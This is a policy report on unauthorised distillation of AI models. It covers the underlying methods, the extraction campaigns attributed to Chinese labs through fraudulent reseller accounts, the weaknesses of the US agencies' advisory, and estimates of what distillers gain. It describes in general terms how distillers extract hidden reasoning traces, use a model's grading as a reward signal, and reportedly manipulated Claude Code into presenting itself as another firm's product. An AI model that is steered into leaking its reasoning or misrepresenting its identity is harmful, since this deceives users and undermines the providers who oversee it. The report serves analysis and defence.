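# Norms, technical defences and law against unauthorised distillation of AI models, and the time available to establish them

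## What is distillation, and when is it unauthorised?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to turn a large model into a small one that does most of the same work at much lower cost. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. A customer who saves enough of those answers can train another model on them. Providers usually forbid this in their terms of service if the new model would compete with their own. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's provider has forbidden it. Since February 2026, US providers have accused Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale, and distillation has become a matter of trade policy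 and national security.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from a US research institute, defines the teacher as the more capable of the two models. This is usually the case, but distillation does not require it.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A neural network that sorts images or writes text computes a score for every possible output, converts the scores into probabilities, and then picks one output. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argues that much of what a network has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to the outputs it doesn't pick. For example, a network that recognises a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities show that a BMW resembles a garbage truck more than a carrot, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't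 contain.

Their method, to which they gave the name distillation, trains the student to reproduce the teacher's whole list of probabilities. The difficulty is that the interesting ones can be so small that they hardly affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors flattened the list first. If $z_i$ is the score for output $i$, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it shrinks the differences. Take a handwritten 2 to which the teacher, at the normal temperature, gives one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. At a temperature of 20 the 2 is only about twice as probable as the 3 and just under three times as probable as the 7, and the student has something to learn from both. Training at that same temperature then minimises $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, where the $p_i$ are the student's own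 probabilities.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller student network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's resulting bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

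All this requires the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The teacher's owner can record all these probabilities, but an outsider normally cannot. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project that distilled a teacher through its API, describes matching probabilities as often infeasible when the teacher is closed. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a newer distillation method, gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples of models that release only their text.

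Text turns out to be enough. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation, where the student should ideally match the teacher's distribution $q(t \mid s)$ over all possible translations $t$ of a sentence $s$, by minimising

$$-\sum_{t} q(t \mid s)\,\log p(t \mid s).$$

The sum has exponentially many terms, so Kim and Rush replaced the whole distribution with $\hat{y}$, the translation that the teacher's search rated highest. This leaves $-\log p(\hat{y} \mid s)$, the ordinary training objective with the teacher's text in place of a human's. Training on $\hat{y}$ beat matching the teacher's probabilities word by word from English to German and did about as well from Thai to English, even though $\hat{y}$ had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability between German and English. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher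 with little loss in quality.

Most distillation from closed models still takes this form. Its known weakness is that the student gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because during training it usually continues a reference text rather than its own earlier words, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains. In newer methods, the student writes its own attempts and gets feedback derived from the teacher's text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this approach from plain training on teacher demonstrations.

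### What a distiller can take from a closed model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It gains broad knowledge but does not yet reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which each of its attempts is scored and the model is adjusted to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

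A distiller, the party that collects a provider's outputs to train its own model, probably uses them mostly in post-training, partly because there are too few for pre-training. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, US security agencies say billions of tokens have been taken from several providers since late 2024, whereas pre-training a large model needs trillions. The distiller must therefore start with a pre-trained model, either its own or one that somebody else has published. A company that owns its teacher model can also use the teacher's probabilities in pre-training.

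According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), a student can learn from the teacher's answers, its reasoning, and its judgements about which answers are better. A single coding task can yield all three.

Suppose the distiller wants a student that programs better. It asks the teacher for a Python function that takes a list of meetings and merges those that overlap, and the teacher returns a dozen lines of code. The distiller's software stores the request and the function together as one training example. Fine-tuning then gives the student the request and adjusts its parameters so that each token of the teacher's function becomes slightly more probable.

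A single training example barely changes a model, so distillation requires many. To test defences, *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) ran the whole process with 10,000 requests (3,000 Python tasks, 3,000 mathematics problems and 4,000 open-ended instructions) and trained on the full set of answers three times. The simulated distiller accepted every answer without checking it. A more careful distiller would run each Python function and discard any that failed.

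The finished function does not show how the teacher arrived at it. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. In the meetings task, the trace might contain a simpler method, a case where it fails because one meeting lies wholly inside another, and a corrected version. If the distiller can get the trace, they can put it between the request and the answer in the training example, and fine-tuning then teaches the student to write such steps itself. Providers typically obscure the full trace. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, treats attempts to extract it as one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

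How much a trace adds seems to depend on the task. When Jiang removed the working from the teacher's answers, the student scored 31.4% on 500 competition mathematics problems, against 67.8% with the working left in. Its score on code did not fall, presumably because a program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. The teacher's separate thinking mode was switched off, so this result concerns working shown in the answer, not a hidden trace. OpenAI tested hidden traces in an internal study on cybersecurity. Students that learned from exact traces generally did better after fine-tuning than students that saw only summaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. But OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training the advantage held only at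 the largest amount of computation tested, and that with less computation the student that saw summaries did better. This evidence suggests that the hidden trace adds something but is not all that the teacher offers. The trace may also be wrong, since the teacher generated it, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* warns against treating it as ground truth.

The distiller uses the teacher's judgements at the reinforcement-learning stage. The student writes, say, eight versions of the meetings function, and the distiller asks the teacher to mark each one against criteria such as correctness and the handling of empty lists. The marks serve as the reward, and training makes the better versions more probable. The student acquires the teacher's standards this way, even though the teacher writes no code at this stage. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*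 (2026) reports grading requests of this kind, which used its model Claude as a reward model, the component that supplies the score in reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a distiller may also ask the teacher to explain its marking in full, and the explanation is then itself a reasoning trace.

These categories can overlap, and a provider that hides its traces blocks only one of several ways to distil its model. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student when its answers passed for the teacher's. This produced a reward from answers alone, without the teacher judging anything. Anthropic also describes distillers who are less interested in solutions than in collecting tens of thousands of tasks for their own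 reinforcement learning. In a February 2026 letter to a congressional committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described Chinese developers moving beyond extracting traces to pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences.

### How distillation differs from stealing the weights

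A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Copying them without permission normally takes a break-in or an insider, but distillation takes neither. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) reports that the operators of one campaign manipulated interactions with the model, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. *PRADA* (2018), an early study of defences, had already observed that a provider can secure a model against physical theft and still leave its API open, because customers pay to use it.

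The distilled model is also a separate network, possibly of a different size and design, that approximates the teacher in the areas where the distiller collected outputs. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the model's quality depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtained and how much computing power it has for training. The teacher's safeguards may not transfer along with its skills.

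For older and simpler models the line was much thinner. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked commercial prediction services that returned a confidence value with each answer. For a logistic regression with $d$ inputs, that value is $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, and rearranging it gives

$$w \cdot x + \beta = \log \frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}.$$

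Each query thus supplies one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries are enough, with high probability, to recover every parameter. Using 650 queries over 70 seconds, the researchers copied a model they had placed on Amazon's service, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. When the service withheld the confidence values, extraction needed up to a hundred times as many queries but still reached over 99% agreement for a variety of models. The same algebra does not work on a modern language model, which has far too many parameters and reveals far too little about them in its text. The finding that carries over is that withholding confidence values can make copying harder without preventing it.

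The distinction also matters in law. In *Learning or Extraction?*, a law journal commentary, Tiwari (2026) points out that weights may qualify as a trade secret while API answers are public by design, and concludes that distillation is "not obviously illegal".

### The same act under different permissions

Whether the training example about overlapping meetings was authorised depends on who made it and on what terms, which the example itself doesn't show. If the teacher's own provider made it to build a cheaper version of its model, this is ordinary compression. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same post in which it accuses others. If the teacher is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and its licence permits training on its outputs, the example is licensed use. If a customer made it through a provider's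 API to train a rival model, against terms the customer had accepted, it is a breach of contract, even if the customer paid full price under its own name. If the customer then sold it to another company that never accepted the terms, Tiwari notes that the buyer may not have breached any contract.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation takes place within a company, or under a permissive licence from an open-source model. Adversarial distillation "often involves covert or indirect access" by malicious actors who see only the teacher's outputs, and it often violates the developer's terms. Because these features are only "often" present, some cases are hard to classify. Lack of permission, concealment and bad intent tend to occur together in the cases that worry the Forum's members, but one can be present without the others. For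 example, a start-up that openly fine-tunes a model on a provider's answers, in breach of the terms, may intend no harm.

The Forum's account of authorised distillation is also too narrow. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* notes that in October 2024 OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its leading models through its API and published instructions for doing so. Those developers worked outside the company and the models were not open source, yet OpenAI had authorised them. The word "unauthorised" avoids both difficulties because it means only that the provider has forbidden the use. Secrecy, motive and legality are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

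### From compression to a policy dispute

Distillation began as a way to save computing power. In 2006 Rich Caruana and his team showed that a small model could learn from labels produced by a larger one, and the 2015 work at Google generalised the idea. By 2019 researchers at the AI company Hugging Face had made DistilBERT, which Techzine describes as 40% smaller than Google's language model BERT with 97% of its performance. Security researchers studied the same process as "model extraction" and asked how a provider could keep customers from copying its model.

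In 2023, Stanford's Alpaca and a similar project, Vicuna, combined these two lines of work by training small open models on the outputs of proprietary ones. Jiang cites them as proof that small open models can acquire substantial capabilities this way. Both were public research projects, and no government treated them as a security matter.

That changed after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model that had cost far less to develop than its US rivals. Within weeks, in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, ITPro reports. Anthropic's accusations and the Frontier Model Forum's brief appeared on the same day in February 2026. In April Michael Kratsios, the US president's chief science and technology adviser, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" in a memo, Newsday reported. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was introduced in the House of Representatives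 the same month, according to The Next Web. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI acknowledged distillation as a legitimate research technique but called the Chinese companies' use of it malicious. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the US had itself "extensively distilled Chinese models", ITPro reports.

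## What is known about the extraction campaigns?

Most public information about these campaigns comes from companies, above all Anthropic, that say Chinese developers distilled their models. US security agencies issued an advisory in September 2026, and Reuters published a review of Chinese documents in November. Only the Reuters review is based largely on records that an outsider could look up.

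### The February disclosures

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. TechInformed reports that on 12 February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US labs, in a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI traced most of the hostile activity to China and a little to Russia, according to Caixin Global (2026).

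Google reported the same month that a single campaign had sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic went into far more detail on 23 February. It counted over 16 million exchanges (an exchange is one request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese labs:

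- MiniMax accounted for over 13 million. Its requests concentrated on coding and on agentic work, in which a model carries out a task of many steps using software tools.
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, through hundreds of accounts. It sought agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.
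- DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000. Besides reasoning and grading, it asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

DeepSeek, whose success had started the dispute, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic did not say what period the 16 million covered, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate from it.

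### How proxy resellers work

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Customers there can buy access from a proxy reseller, which forwards their requests to the model through accounts it controls and sends back the answers. Chinese resellers are known as "transfer stations". A reseller holds many accounts, some with the provider and some on cloud platforms that also offer the model. The provider sees the reseller's account but not the customer behind it, and when it bans one account the others keep working. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

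Many of these accounts depend on fraud, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Resellers open them under false identities, pay with stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers.

Distillers are only some of the resellers' clients. One reseller account in the same report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for virus research. A studio that ran fake dating profiles also bought its access from a reseller. The volume of requests through a reseller therefore does not show how much distillation is taking place. An account does not identify a particular lab either, because some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

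Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts it bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. Its evidence for MiniMax's motive is circumstantial, namely that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own. A lab that buys transcripts may never send the provider a request, so a count of each lab's exchanges would miss that lab.

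### From 16 million exchanges to nearly 200 million

In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. It counted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September report gave higher figures again and covered seven Chinese labs. Anthropic gave counts for five of them, which add up to about 190 million exchanges.

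| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods differ so much that the total means little. Moonshot has a higher raw count than DeepSeek, but dividing each count by the number of days in its period gives DeepSeek a much higher daily average.

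Some of the jump since February is probably growth in distillation, but Anthropic had also become better at tying accounts to labs. The two Alibaba figures show how much this could matter. At least 122 million of the exchanges in the September count are missing from the June one. Anthropic doesn't say whether they took place after the period that the letter covered or whether it attributed them to Alibaba only later.

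Not every exchange became training data. The Alibaba campaign comes closest to using exchanges directly as training data. Its operators had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, saved the results and turned them into fine-tuning examples. But Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering on its own training systems. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to produce better versions for training.

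According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as coming from their own models. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period. It then saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. The rest may have been used only to give Moonshot's customers better answers than Kimi would have given. That would still breach Anthropic's terms and deceive the customers, but it wouldn't be distillation.

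The relaying also exposed the customers' data to an American company. The data included working passwords for a Russian government database and footage from surveillance cameras in Chengdu. The Chinese business outlet Caixin put the leak of Chinese users' data in the headline of its report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a much smaller operation. It had noticed low-level attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it recorded 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. It eventually found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. It did not disclose how many users had links to Moonshot, which models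 they targeted or how often they succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3. This particular campaign can have contributed very little, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the surge. Only the small amount of activity in early July could have come in time.

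### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September the US government made the accusation in its own name, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that six companies have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also recommend ways for providers to detect distillers and make answers less useful to them.

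| Company | When | Teachers named | Said to have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Reasoning, legal tasks, writing and agentic functions for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen entries from the same four families, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering and mathematics for Kimi K2 and K3 |
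| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning traces and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude and five GPT models | Coding and agentic functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning traces |

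The Z.AI entry follows the summary in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. All six companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in that report.

The advisory is unusually specific for a government document about which models supplied which skills, but much less specific about how the agencies know. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot name the teacher models and what they were used for, but not the logs, documents or witnesses behind these claims. The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work. This inference is weak, because a company can distil extensively even if distillation contributes only part of its product.

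Some of the conduct they describe is not distillation. For example, MiniMax reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies name both teacher and student models, and the release dates cast doubt on the DeepSeek entry. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve teachers, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had certainly been released by then. A third, "GPT-4 Mini", matches no official product name but may mean GPT-4o mini, which was also available. Claude 3.7 followed in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released at the end of September 2025, although the agencies date the end of the campaign to "mid-2025".

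The agencies may mean the whole V3 and R1 families, which would make most of the list possible. DeepSeek kept the old names when it updated its models, and it released new versions of both during 2025.

But this reading undercuts another of their claims. They call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3, which was trained before 2025, so models released in 2025 cannot have supplied data for it. Of the models on the advisory's list, only the early GPT-4 models could have. DeepSeek may well have distilled those, and Microsoft's observations from 2024 point that way.

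The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro, one of its supposed teachers, came out in November. A later update to M2 would explain this too.

The claim about Moonshot and Claude Fable 5 is harder to judge. The agencies say that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026, about five weeks before K3's release. That is far too short for Fable 5 to have shaped all of K3, but long enough for a round of fine-tuning near the end. Labs can switch to a new teacher model quickly, as MiniMax did within a day of one Claude release.

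Anthropic is the company best placed to confirm the agencies' claim, but its own report fits the claim poorly, and this is a bigger problem than the dates. The report appeared on 10 September, two days after the advisory, and describes the campaigns it attributes to Chinese labs as aimed at Opus, a different class of Claude model. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos class. That case is probably Zhipu's, since Anthropic describes Zhipu trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and giving up. Anthropic says that the "vast majority" of the requests Moonshot relayed in its ten-day sample went to Opus. The agencies may know of something that Anthropic left out, such as Fable 5 transcripts that Moonshot bought from a reseller.

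Other entries suggest that the lists were compiled in haste. The agencies list "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" as two of Moonshot's teachers, but the first is a nickname for the second. They also list OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose permissive licence would normally authorise training on its outputs. These entries do not disprove the campaigns, but they mean that the lists of teachers need independent support before anyone relies on them.

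### What Chinese documents show

The Reuters review avoids the problem of attribution because it draws on Chinese researchers' descriptions of their own work. Its reporters examined more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to produce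 plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems. Reuters found companies building software to automate the process and specialist workers preparing the training material.

These records show that Chinese developers in both industry and universities train on the outputs of American models, and that some see no reason to hide it. The published projects are small, however. The Shanghai set has 10,750 examples, while Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. A paper that openly names the model it distilled is also poor evidence of a covert campaign. Government documents encourage distillation for manufacturing, but Reuters found none instructing companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the agencies' claim that Beijing probably knew of the campaigns, but does not support the stronger idea that it ordered them.

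### How good is the attribution?

A provider that accuses a lab of distillation must show that the lab sent the requests and that it trained a model on the answers. To show who sent the requests, Anthropic cites matching IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata (the details that accompany each request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. If true, this is strong evidence, because such matches rarely arise by chance. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans, but that comparison would prove little by itself.

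The second step is harder because a provider cannot watch another company's training run. In February Anthropic inferred the purpose from the requests, which were repetitive, narrow and aimed at the skills most valuable for training. By September it was making claims that required evidence beyond traffic patterns. It named the Qwen versions that Alibaba had trained on Claude's reasoning, and reported that Zhipu's employees had switched targets because they thought safeguards elsewhere were weaker.

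The most likely explanation is that the labs used Claude for some of this work. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Reading a distiller's code gives a provider much better evidence than request counts alone.

Almost none of this evidence is public. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post contains summaries and one prompt that approximates the real ones. The September report lists web domains and a network address for the operators of the fake dating profiles, but nothing comparable for any of the distillation cases. OpenAI gave no technical evidence when it named Moonshot and told a reporter that it would share nothing further "for security reasons" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation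 attack*). Withholding details is reasonable because they would show distillers what had given them away, but it means outsiders must take the attribution on trust.

Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's systems in early July and recovered hidden reasoning from them. The same attacks stopped working after the researchers told the providers. The weakness that OpenAI and Anthropic describe was therefore real, although the test cannot show who exploited it.

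Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all name Moonshot, which is some further evidence of its involvement, but the three are not independent sources. Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other labs and the authorities, and Caixin Global describes OpenAI and Anthropic as champions of the government's investigation, so the agencies may be partly repeating what the companies told them. No court has tested the companies' logs either. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that US companies had chosen lobbying over civil suits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

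The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls, which it already supported. Fortune (2026) discussed the accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That settlement weakens Anthropic's standing to complain about other people's training data, but it isn't evidence about who sent the requests.

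### What the accused have answered

Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the February accusations. In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

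Moonshot's denial came before the agencies' claim about Fable 5 and Anthropic's account of the relayed requests. It contradicts the agencies' claim but is consistent with Anthropic's account, because Moonshot could have forwarded customers' requests to Claude without building K3 from the answers.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. The ministry said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The advisory's dating errors give some support to the factual objection. The point about distillation would hold even if every exchange had taken place as Anthropic describes, but it does not address the false identities and stolen cards.

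Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor in the developers' progress, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Another source said that Chinese developers had recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection for training.

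## How much does a distiller gain?

Even a complete log of every exchange would not show how much distillation improved the resulting models. Providers and governments need some estimate of that gain to judge whether a defence is worthwhile, because defences also have drawbacks. Stricter account checks, for example, turn away honest customers. That is easier to accept if distillation explains most of Chinese developers' progress than if it saves them a few weeks of work.

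### From exchanges to tokens

Providers count exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens, and Anthropic's February post did not give the average length of an exchange. If a request and its answer take 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek come to 0.3 billion tokens, and the 16 million it attributed to all three labs come to 32 billion. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* That is plausible for agentic work, where files and tool results add length.

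The costs below assume $25 per million tokens, the price of output from Claude Opus 4.5 at its launch in November 2025. They are overestimates, because providers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

| Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Cost | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (DeepSeek, February count) | 0.3 billion | $7,500 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | $37,500 to $94,000 |
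| 16 million (three labs, February count) | 32 billion | $800,000 | 160 to 400 billion | $4 million to $10 million |
| 151 million (Alibaba, May to July) | 302 billion | $7.6 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | $38 million to $94 million |

The teacher's answers were too few to have replaced pre-training. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. The 32 billion tokens would be 0.2% of that, and Alibaba's exchanges would be 2% at the shorter length. At the longest length, Alibaba's share would be about a quarter, but much of this would be repetition, since software working through an API usually resends the whole conversation with each new step.

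Post-training needs far less data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours strong countermeasures, cites an estimate that the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. Lambert gives a figure of 20 billion for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. Even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, the February total of exchanges exceeds both figures.

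CNAS argues that a third of the February total would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". On Lambert's figures, a third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. More importantly, the three labs did not take equal shares. DeepSeek's own exchanges would be between 5% and 59% of the size of R1's set, depending on their length. Lambert expects them to have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

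### What students learn in controlled studies

The ideal experiment would train the same Chinese base model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that no outside analyst has the base model, the lab's own training data or the distilled data. Studies on smaller models are the closest available substitute.

In its 2025 report on its R1 model, DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It fine-tuned one copy on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and trained another by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the distilled model scored 72.6%, the other 47.0% and R1 itself 79.8%. The distilled model was further behind R1 on graduate-level science questions (62.1% against 71.5%) and on programming (57.2% against 65.9%).

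This is strong evidence that distillation can beat independent training for a model of that size. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its full reasoning traces, while a distiller of Claude would have to extract or reconstruct Claude's. The report cautions that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

A student can improve with far less data. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 problems, with reasoning traces from a Gemini model that still displayed them. The student's score on the 30 AIME problems rose from 8 to 15, while the teacher scored 18. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples raised the student's score to 16, and training on 1,000 examples chosen at random from it raised the score only to 11. A difference of one problem means little in so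 small a test, but selection mattered more than volume. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a distiller gained.

Results in mathematics may overstate how much a distiller gains. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small student models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the students' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but the students barely improved on tasks that the training data did not cover. Using a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

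For a lab near the frontier, the gain probably depends on what it can already do. Lambert expects large gains in areas where the lab has no training process of its own, such as a new kind of physics problem. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), which calls the effect oversold, similarly describes the teacher's data as an efficient way to get reasoning started. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers. A smaller, unexpected model often works better, and some teachers' outputs make the student worse.

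### Core of Chinese progress, or one input?

The agencies' advisory calls distillation the core of Chinese companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, Khaleej Times reports. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), which investigated how Chinese firms acquire chips, chipmaking tools and model capabilities, concluded that without these foreign supplies China "could not field a competitive AI industry". This conclusion covers imported equipment, memory and restricted chips as well as distillation, so it does not show how much distillation contributes. A second congressional report, in November, makes the milder claim that some Chinese developers used distillation to accelerate their progress, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in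 US systems*.

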